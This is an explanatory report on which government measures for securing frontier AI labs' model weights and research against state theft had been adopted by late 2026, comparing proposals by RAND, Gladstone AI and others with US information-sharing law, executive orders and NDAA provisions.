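# Which recommendations for securing frontier AI labs governments had adopted by the end of 2026

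## What the proposals of 2023 to 2025 asked for, and how adoption is scored

Frontier AI security is the protection of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the research behind them, against theft and sabotage. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, or labs. Security specialists worry most about attacks on these private firms by foreign intelligence services, which have resources that few companies can match.

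Between 2023 and 2025, research institutes, consultancies and the labs themselves published proposals for dealing with that mismatch. Most of their requests to governments were of five kinds: have intelligence agencies brief labs on threats, have official bodies write security guidance for labs, help check the backgrounds of lab staff before they get access, help build or approve secure sites for AI computing, and legally require labs to protect their models. By December 2026, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had acted on some of these requests but not others.

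### Model weights and the motive for theft

A large language model is a network of many simple calculations, each containing an adjustable number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. The file of trained weights is, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who copies it and has computers to run it on can use what the lab built.

RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, focused *Securing AI Model Weights* on weights rather than other assets such as training data and source code, because stealing the weights spares a thief the expense of developing the model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the data and algorithmic improvements that went into them. A thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND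 put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that such models process). The thief would also need the architecture, the layout of the network before training, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be worked out from them. The sums have since grown. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, describes investments in the billions that a thief would not have to match.

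Money is only part of the reason to prevent theft. A lab can monitor how customers use its models and cut off those who misuse them, but it can do neither with a stolen copy. The thief could run the model without some of the maker's safety mechanisms and without the company's oversight, a danger that ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) ranks above any leak of users' conversations. The lab also cannot take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

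Weights are also easier to guard than most of a lab's secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so copying them out takes time and leaves traces. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that answers queries and does not allow bulk copying. The lab cannot easily keep them on computers with no outside connection, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour.

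Distillation is a different problem from stealing weights, although news reports often call both theft. It means training one model on another's outputs, which copies abilities without taking the weights. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the distiller uses the model as a customer, so labs fight it by monitoring accounts and queries. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described Chinese distillation tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The NSA gathers signals intelligence and protects classified systems, and CISA helps civilian bodies and companies defend their networks.

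Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Labs have responded by recruiting from the intelligence world, OpenAI reportedly from the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, a firm that tracks state-backed espionage, as saying that spies now target big technology companies the way they target countries. These statements all come from people whose profession is countering spies. They show that people with inside knowledge of espionage regard the labs as a target, but none confirms that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

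The labs also hold secrets besides model weights. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Ynet reported that the American authorities added that the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy seeking those discoveries would look for research notes and could leave the model alone.

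### RAND's five security levels

RAND's lasting contribution is a scale of five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) that ranks a lab by the most capable attacker it could probably keep away from its model weights.

SL1 should hold against amateurs, and SL2 against a competent professional who goes after easy targets. SL3 should hold against criminal syndicates and against insiders who use their legitimate access to steal, leak or sabotage. SL4 should hold against routine operations by the world's leading state hacking units. SL5 should hold against the few operations that the most capable states make a top priority, with years of preparation and almost unlimited money.

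RAND's security levels set out the defences that a lab would need against each of five classes of hacking operation. To develop the levels, RAND's researchers first sorted operations into these classes by resources and skill. They then listed the routes by which someone could reach a lab's weights. They kept a route if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public. Next, experts estimated how feasible each route would be for each class of attacker, saw the tentative scores, and debated them in workshops.

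The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The feasibility scores are rounded averages of such experts' opinions. Most of them commented on only a minority of the routes, and they disagreed considerably on some questions. RAND also describes its classes of attacker as thresholds on a continuum. A statement that a lab "is at SL3" is therefore an expert judgement rather than a precise measurement, and a difference of half a level should not carry much weight, though the gap between SL3 and SL5 is significant.

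### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people who knew the results, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. A lab at SL3 can keep out criminals and other groups without state backing, but cannot count on keeping out a government's hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither lab was "even fully" at SL3 and that SL3 itself was well below what a lab would need against China. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reproduces her remarks.

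Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. An assessor without that access may miss bad controls as easily as good ones, so the objection lowers confidence in the exact level, but the error could be in either direction.

According to Faisal, Anthropic had already conceded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The company said its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-day flaws (weaknesses that the software's maker does not yet know about). It added that no other frontier developer met that bar either and that it was investing heavily to reach it. Mehta describes the concession similarly. Those two kinds of attacker sit roughly where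 SL3 ends and SL4 begins, so the company's statement and the leaked reviews both support the most important conclusion here, that a capable state could probably get in. The evidence against OpenAI is thinner, since it comes from the two unnamed people and Rosen.

Closing the gap would slow the labs' work on their next models. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from external networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access to sensitive material. A lab that accepts the delay bears all of it, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who have no say in the lab's budget. This is the usual reason for bringing in a government. Rosen wants the state to help, with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, wants it to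 impose requirements. She said the labs could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Proposals of both sorts had been in print for years by then.

### Advice to labs

The earliest proposal, a RAND study, made recommendations to the labs' own security teams and none to governments. RAND published an interim version by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny in 2023, and the final version in May 2024. RAND states that governments could do more to help, but that such efforts are beyond the study's scope.

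The study proposes nothing compulsory, but later authors put one of its arguments to political use. Labs had begun to publish frameworks that matched a model's dangers to the safeguards it would need, and RAND pointed out that outsiders could not tell how much protection a promise of "strong security" in such a framework offered. A common scale would let policymakers ask a precise question, whether they meant to regulate a company or only to hold it to its word. RAND also warned that adequate protection would need far more investment than the labs were on course to make, and that this investment had to start at once.

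Strictly speaking, a government cannot adopt advice addressed to labs, but it can turn that advice into guidance or law, which changes its status.

### Requests to governments

Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, was near the other end of the range. The US State Department commissioned Gladstone's first report, *Defense in Depth*, which appeared in early 2024. The report called for interim safeguards, followed by a permanent regime with a new federal agency, licences for training models above a set amount of computing power, and legal liability for developers. Developers would have to meet security requirements, among other conditions, to get permission to operate.

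The consultancy continued to argue that the labs were poorly defended. When The Washington Times (2024) asked the companies about its findings in June 2024, Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Edouard Harris thought security was "far lower" still at smaller labs. He also called it an illusion that any time a lab spends on safety and security is time in which China catches up, which is the standard objection to such rules.

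In the same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on where AI was heading. He argued that the labs were in effect handing their secrets to China, and he worried about algorithmic ideas at least as much as about weights. He thought private companies could not defend themselves against a determined state. He expected the American government to end up running the development of superintelligence as a national project before the end of the decade, with isolated data centres and strict vetting. This would be an unusual form of compulsion, because the state would take over the work itself and have little left to regulate.

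Three documents followed in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats advanced AI much as strategists treat nuclear weapons. Its best-known idea is that great powers would be deterred from bidding for dominance because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. The paper includes the protection of model weights under non-proliferation, a second strand meant to keep dangerous models and the chips that run them away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It deals mainly with what states do to one another, and duties on labs are secondary.

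The other two came from the labs, in response to a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Anthropic asked for channels for labs and intelligence agencies to exchange threat information, faster security clearances (the government vetting required to see classified material), and joint work on security standards. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which labs would cooperate with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Both companies wanted the government's help with security. Neither made a binding duty to protect weights its main request, which is unsurprising because the duty would have fallen on the companies themselves.

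Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. The report examines what a government-backed national superintelligence project would need to survive Chinese espionage and sabotage. It focuses on data centres, supply chains and staff, whereas Gladstone's earlier work had focused on licensing.

Later in 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a proposal for a sprint to SL5 on RAND's scale. The institute wanted government and industry to work out quickly, and together, how to protect AI systems against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The proposal relies more on government help and shared engineering than on penalties.

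RAND returned to the subject the same year and took up the question it had earlier set aside. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American regimes that make companies meet security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people from government, industry and cybersecurity. They found that a regime needs a body with the authority and expertise to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and some means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, compliance was worse and security gaps were more common. They used these findings to develop four approaches, without choosing among them.

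Their most demanding approach needs an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer of high-risk models would register them, assess itself, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for approval. It would then be subject to inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and break-in tests by independent government teams. The requirements would include protection against attacks by states. A developer that fell short would face a corrective plan, then rising penalties, and finally the suspension of its operations.

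Under a milder approach, the government would buy AI only from developers with a security authorisation, extending the programme that already approves cloud services for federal use. Developers that did not want the government's business could ignore the requirement. Under another approach, industry would run its own certification scheme, which would be voluntary to join but binding on members. Under the lightest approach, there would be no regime. Companies would regulate themselves, and the government would help them with standards, intelligence, break-in tests and access to its vetting programmes.

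The table sets the proposals side by side. It lists what stood at the centre of each and leaves out minor points.

| Proposal | Addressed to | Main requests | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 and 2024 | Labs | Defences for labs to build, level by level | None |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | US government | Legal duties, through licences | High: a new agency with power to refuse permission |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | US government and labs | Secure sites, vetting | Highest: a state project |
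| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | US government | Protection of weights and chips as non-proliferation | Secondary to deterrence between states |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US government | Threat information, clearances, standards | Low |
| OpenAI, 2025 | US government | Information sharing within a partnership | None: voluntary, with relief from state laws |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 | US government | Secure sites, supply chains, vetting | High inside a state-backed project |
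| Institute for Progress, 2025 | US government and labs | Standards and facilities fit for SL5 | Low: mostly public support |
| Mitch and colleagues, 2025 | US government and industry | Standards, testing, threat information, vetting, legal duties | Four options, from none to statute |

Nearly everyone in the table agrees that labs need intelligence which only governments have. They disagree about whether a lab that receives it will then spend enough on security, which Mitch and colleagues treat as the deciding question. Someone who thinks frontier AI could one day cause a catastrophe, and that market incentives will not prevent it, has reason to want enforced standards, while someone less worried about the risks has reason to prefer certification or voluntary cooperation. Mitch and colleagues also take the drawbacks of compulsion seriously, since strict rules could slow innovation, shut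 out small firms and weaken American companies against foreign rivals. Harris answers the worry about foreign rivals by arguing that a lead over China is worth little when China can copy the result. His argument holds only if security is as poor as he thinks, and the assessments of December 2026 give it more support than it had in 2024.

### The adoption scale

This report uses a fixed set of seven scores to compare what governments did with what the proposals asked of them. An invented recommendation shows how the scores differ: once a year, government specialists should try to break into each frontier lab's systems, then tell the lab what they found. Some of the American examples involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

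| Score | What earns it | The yearly break-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty | A law, regulation or enforceable order obliges labs to do the thing, and a public body can act against a lab that does not | A statute obliges every large lab to admit the testers each year, and a regulator can fine one that refuses |
| Government programme | A public body offers or runs the thing as a standing activity, with a mandate, staff or money, and labs choose whether to take part | The NSA has a funded team that tests any lab that applies |
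| Guidance | An official document tells labs what to do, and nothing follows if they ignore it | CISA publishes a manual that recommends a yearly test and explains how to prepare |
| Voluntary arrangement | A public body and one or more particular labs agree to do the thing, and either side can walk away | One lab signs an agreement that lets CAISI test its defences |
| Proposed only | A bill, draft rule or official plan contains the thing, and nobody has put it into effect | A senator introduces a testing bill, and it waits in committee |
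| Withdrawn | A government adopted or formally announced the thing and then revoked it, dropped it or let it lapse | One president orders the tests and the next cancels the order |
| None found | No public sign that a government has taken the matter up | No law, programme, document, agreement or bill mentions such tests |

A few rules settle borderline cases. If a government has taken several measures on one recommendation, the score is based on the firmest one that has not been repealed or withdrawn. A duty that a legislature has enacted with a fixed starting date counts as binding even before that date, provided the date appears beside the score. A condition in a government contract counts as a programme, because a lab can avoid it by declining the contract. A legislature's order to an agency places no duty on labs, so it counts as a programme or as guidance, depending on what the agency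 must deliver. An intention announced in a government strategy counts as "proposed only" until someone acts on it.

The scale measures how firmly a government has committed itself, not how much safer the labs become. A statute that requires only a weak yearly test would still earn the top score, while a voluntary arrangement in which NSA experts find every weakness at a single lab would score lower. A score therefore needs a note on fit whenever a measure covers only part of what the proposal asked for, such as when the measure requires labs to publish a security plan but the proposal called for them to reach a given level of security.

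"None found" also needs more careful reading here than in most fields, because the score reflects only public information and intelligence agencies do not publicise their dealings with companies. An agency could be testing a lab's defences under a classified agreement.

### Why a match does not show a cause

Mitch and colleagues included yearly break-in tests in their strictest approach in 2025. If Congress passed a law on such tests, the match alone would not show that RAND had persuaded it. Governments were testing the defences of sensitive organisations long before anyone worried about model weights, and a legislator frightened by the same news from the labs could have thought of the idea independently.

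Government officials can also influence the proposals. RAND interviewed six national security officials for its 2024 study, and its acknowledgements thank Neuberger, who was then serving in the White House. When a government measure resembles a proposal of this kind, the idea may have come from officials before the think tank published it. Ideas may also have come from the labs, whose staff made up the largest group of interviewees and which later sent the White House their own requests.

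Better evidence of influence would come from how the measure was made. A bill or an official explanation might cite the proposal by name, or a draft might change in a way that the proposal's authors had requested when they met its drafters. Distinctive wording also helps. A rule that required "SL4" would owe something to RAND, whereas one that required "strong cybersecurity" could have had many sources. Drafters sometimes say in testimony or interviews where they got an idea, which is useful, though people who want credit or want to avoid blame have reasons to distort their accounts. Dates alone cannot establish influence, but they can rule it out, because a proposal cannot have caused a measure that officials drafted before they could have seen the proposal.

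## Threat briefings and information sharing in the United States

Mitch and colleagues made the most detailed request for threat briefings, as part of the lightest of their four approaches. They wanted one federal agency to be the labs' security contact. Labs would receive intelligence through security clearances or declassified summaries, and American intelligence agencies would give threats to labs a higher priority. Congress would clarify that the law protects labs that share information, and AI companies might get their own information-sharing centre.

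### How the sharing would work

The researchers had heard from people in industry that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with a confusing number of agencies. In the remedy they sketched, an intelligence agency learns of a phishing campaign, in which hackers send deceptive messages to lab staff. The agency writes a "tearline", a version of its report that omits anything that could expose its sources. The lead agency passes this to the labs' security teams, who search their systems for traces of the campaign and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency then combines the replies, removes the labs' names and sends the results to the intelligence agencies, which can give more detail to any lab that found traces.

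An employee with a clearance could see more than a tearline contains, but could not share the additional information with most colleagues and would have to read it in a specially secured room. Google already handles classified data, but newer labs may not have such rooms.

Mitch and colleagues borrow a division of intelligence into strategic, operational and tactical. Strategic intelligence covers long-term trends, such as whether, and how hard, a foreign state is trying to obtain frontier models, and helps executives decide how much to spend on security. Operational intelligence describes particular campaigns and the methods of the groups behind them, so that managers and analysts can plan defences. Tactical intelligence gives security teams details they can use immediately, such as an internet address that attackers are using or a flaw that needs a patch.

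One industry interviewee complained that the government supplied too much tactical data, which companies can often get for themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. Though only one person's opinion, this fits the labs' situation. A lab can buy lists of malicious addresses from a security firm, but it has no comparable way to learn what a foreign intelligence service has been told to steal. Whether SL3 is good enough depends on what that service is after.

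The researchers also warned that more sharing does not always improve security. The government had set up many forums that companies barely used, or that did not improve the quality of threat information. In a 2019 survey they cite, only 17 percent of security practitioners whose organisations used threat intelligence called industry sharing bodies their main source, and about as many named a government programme. Too much information can also make important warnings easier to miss. Mitch and colleagues therefore wanted officials to first ask labs what they needed, and to use existing forums where possible.

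### The centre promised in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to Mitch and colleagues, it includes three ideas close to their own: an information-sharing centre for AI, more intelligence collection on AI-related risks, and better exchange of threat information between the government and labs.

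Many industries already have centres of this kind, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Companies join their sector's ISAC to tell each other about attacks and weaknesses, often because they trust their peers more than a federal agency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to set up an AI-ISAC.

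Six months later, in February 2026, the centre was still under discussion. Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and told reporters he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials do not seem to have announced an opening since then, though a small centre could have started work quietly. In July, Hersman (2026) was still arguing for an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

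The delay may partly reflect doubt about whether AI needs a new centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the response to the plan from the information technology industry's own centre (IT-ISAC), argues for using existing centres. The IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Mitch and colleagues had also suggested a special group for labs inside it, with a separate centre only if labs showed strong demand. Labs were already sharing information on vulnerabilities and threats through other channels, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

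The idea for the centre cannot have come from the finished RAND report, which came out after the plan and cites it. Anthropic's earlier request for channels between labs and intelligence agencies could have influenced officials, but many industries already had ISACs, so they could have thought of one without a lab's suggestion.

### The sharing law

A company that reports an attack may worry that customers will sue it, that regulators will treat talks with competitors as collusion, or that journalists will obtain what it told the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, and it exempts what they share from freedom-of-information requests.

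When Mitch and colleagues wrote, the act was due to expire in September 2025. They wanted Congress to make clear that the protections covered labs and to add AI-specific vulnerabilities to the definitions. Congress did not pass a long-term renewal, even without these changes. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and the bill that reopened the federal government on 12 November restored it until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again at the end of January, and Congress revived it in early February, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026). A law approved on 2 September 2026 moved the expiry date from the end of that month to 11 December, and that date still stood on 5 December.

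The obstacle to a long-term renewal of the act is a dispute over social media that has little to do with AI. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, will accept such a renewal only with an amendment that stops the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) describes bipartisan bills to extend the act for ten years, one of which passed its House committee unanimously in 2025 and then waited for a floor vote. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to include an extension through 2035 in the annual defence bill, the NDAA.

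The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started to share, or wanted to share more. Many frontier labs are too young to have long-established sharing arrangements, so they could be among those affected.

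Daniel also thought the act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that the act would benefit from new ones for threats such as distillation attacks. A suspicious number of questions from a paying customer is less clearly a sign of a cyber threat than an intruder's malware is.

### What a May 2026 memo still requested

In May 2026, Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino wrote a memo, *After Mythos*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The White House was then considering executive action on frontier AI, and Anthropic had recently said that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for public release. *After Mythos* shows what two specialists thought the government had left undone almost a year after the Action Plan.

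Rosen and Covino asked the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers, and to data centres that hold their model weights, for voluntary threat detection and analysis. The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, offers free threat intelligence and break-in tests, but mainly to the defence industry. A lab with a defence contract might therefore already qualify, but Rosen and Covino wanted the service to cover frontier developers whether or not they had one.

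They also wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to become the federal hub for information on AI risks, working with CAISI. The office would send timely warnings to other agencies and to industry at suitable classification levels. The RAND report proposed a similar arrangement centred on a different agency.

Both proposals mention the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which ranks the subjects on which American agencies collect intelligence, but they recommend different priorities. Mitch and colleagues wanted the framework to rank threats to labs appropriately. Rosen and Covino wanted agencies to collect intelligence on rivals' computing power, models, talent and doctrine, to give warning of when China might catch up. An agency could do all of that and still learn little about a plan to break into a lab such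 as Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order begins with a statement of policy that includes protecting American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but its later sections do not say how labs should protect their models.

The provision closest to information sharing is a "clearinghouse" for software flaws. The order gave the Treasury Department, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, 30 days to form it with the voluntary participation of AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. AI models had become good at finding such flaws, and without coordination several organisations might scan the same program or disclose a flaw before a patch was available. The clearinghouse would coordinate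 the scanning, check the findings, prioritise repairs and help distribute the patches.

In July, the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Given the timing and purpose, this is probably the clearinghouse. It could give labs some protection, since they run much of the same software as everyone else and a patch closes a possible route to their weights. In Mitch and colleagues' terms, though, the information is tactical, and a lab could not learn from it which foreign intelligence service is trying to break in.

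Another section deals with models that have advanced hacking abilities. Agencies must develop a classified way to measure those abilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers "as appropriate". Labs could therefore receive classified information from the government, but it would concern a model's hacking abilities rather than threats to the lab.

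The same section requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a lab can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which are meant to keep the model safe while officials work with it. Joining the framework does not commit a lab to any level of security on its own premises.

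The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That could include someone who used AI to steal from a lab, but the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Compared with the May memo, the order gave the NSA an important role in judging models but left out the partnership that Rosen and Covino had asked it to extend. It also did not make the intelligence director's office a hub for AI threats.

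### The warning about distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the most detailed official account so far of a foreign campaign against American labs. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had drawn billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

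The companies used the models in breach of the makers' terms, and the advisory describes no theft of weights. They sent requests through cloud providers and resellers, used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. If a lab blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. Some campaigns tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a rival model.

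It gives labs three main recommendations. They should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new subscription that runs at its limit from the first day. They should subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. They should also compare findings with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each of them.

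Whether competitors can safely follow this last piece of advice depends partly on the 2015 information-sharing act. They risk antitrust claims when they exchange information about customers, and the act protects them if the information falls within its definitions. The agencies gave the advice about three months before the act was due to expire, and Congress had not yet added the language on distillation that Daniel wanted.

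The advisory is mostly operational intelligence, but it includes a strategic judgement that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Much of the raw evidence is probably in the labs' own query records. The government could add the names of those behind the accounts and its view of what Beijing knew, both of which a lab would struggle to establish alone. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list may be wrong, but the error does not invalidate the general finding.

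The document shows that intelligence agencies can warn labs about a threat in enough detail for them to act. However, it came out almost two years after the campaigns began, and anyone could read it, including the six companies. Following all of its recommendations would help a lab prevent copying but not break-ins.

### Briefings and the question of who gives them

There is little evidence of private briefings, and a lab that received a classified briefing could not describe it. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that Google and Microsoft already took part in classified intelligence sharing. At least one lab's parent company therefore had such access by March 2025, though the expert did not say whether the intelligence concerned its AI models.

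CISA's unclassified work is better documented. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a standing forum for government and industry, ran exercises in which AI companies talked through their response to an imagined attack. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook that explains how AI developers and users can voluntarily share information on incidents. The forum takes in reports from companies, removes identifying details and passes them on. Mitch and colleagues suggested building on the forum, and noted that the playbook could explicitly include signs of an intrusion. This work predates their request, and its main purpose was never to tell labs what spies are planning.

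CISA has also lost capacity since then. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer and had not received early access to Mythos, although other agencies had. An industry source said that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. A similar complaint had led Mitch and colleagues to ask for a single contact.

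Proposals differ on which agency that contact should be. OpenAI had suggested CAISI in 2025, while Mitch and colleagues thought CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better. The Commerce Department announced in June 2025 that CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, which is a narrower job than passing on threat information. In August 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a new report recommending that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as lead agency. The designation would open up federal services to the industry.

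The White House added an AI task force in the autumn. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that CISA was absent from public discussion of the group, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure as a result. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), relying on Reuters, reported that the task force's members met on 12 November and discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. They adopted no rule. The standards under discussion would bring information from labs to the government, which labs might value less than receiving information from the government.

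### Scores for December 2026

The 2015 act is hard to score because it protects labs but does not require them to do anything. "Government programme" is the closest fit, because labs may choose whether to use what the government offers. If Congress lets the act lapse on 11 December, the score will change to "withdrawn". Declassified summaries are scored as "guidance" because of the September advisory. Clearances are scored separately, together with staff vetting.

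| Part of the request | Score | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One lead agency for labs | None found | CAISI is the contact for testing and research, and no agency has the equivalent role for threat intelligence |
| Declassified summaries of threats | Guidance | One detailed public advisory, on distillation and not on theft of weights |
| Higher intelligence priority for threats to labs | Proposed only | The AI Action Plan covers AI-related risks in general; the current ranking is secret |
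| Legal protection for sharing | Government programme, due to expire on 11 December 2026 | Protects companies in general; Congress has not added AI-specific definitions |
| AI information-sharing centre | Proposed only | Still under discussion in February 2026, with no known opening; the separate clearinghouse handles software flaws |

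## Federal security guidance and contract conditions for AI developers

Section 6601 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the NSA to publish guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to make security a condition of its AI contracts. Anthropic had asked the White House for joint work on security standards in March 2025, and Mitch and colleagues wanted official help with standards even under the lightest of their four approaches. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that the annual defence bill has carried most successful federal legislation on AI since late 2022.

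### What the NSA must write

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the U.S. Congress set three requirements for the guidance, including that the NSA identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI. The NSA must pay particular attention to problems unique to protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, such as keeping weights secret while customers query the model.

The NSA must also identify which parts of the AI supply chain, or of a model's development and use, would help a hostile state that gained access to them. For example, a detailed training recipe could speed up the state's own AI work, and control of an equipment supplier could let it sabotage an American data centre.

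Finally, the guidance must include strategies to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from attacks by states. Most security teams would recognise these five categories, which were the headings of the original Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

The director of the NSA "may" work with other agencies, researchers and companies on a voluntary basis, and may provide computing resources for this work. A lab can therefore decline to show the NSA how it stores its weights, and the NSA can write the guidance without consulting any lab. Either choice could weaken the guidance, because labs know their own systems best.

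The section sets no deadline. It also lets the director choose who receives the guidance and whether to publish it "at unclassified or classified levels". A classified manual that only a few cleared employees could read would apparently satisfy the law. Labs are not required to read or follow the guidance.

### What the earlier bills would have added

Two bills from 2025 would have given the NSA much more detailed orders. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the House version, the U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), in June. It called the guidance an "AI Security Playbook". A Senate version, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, followed in November. Democrat Mark Kelly and Republican Todd Young sponsored it, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. Neither bill had become law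 by early 2026, but section 6601 addresses much of the same subject matter.

| Subject | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced thieves | The same | States |
| Specific defences | Protection of weights, vetting, access controls and counterintelligence, as part of a study of a government-run project | Protection of weights, vetting, access controls and counterintelligence | None named |
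| Government's role | Find out which security levels would need substantial government involvement, and how it would work | No such study | No such study |
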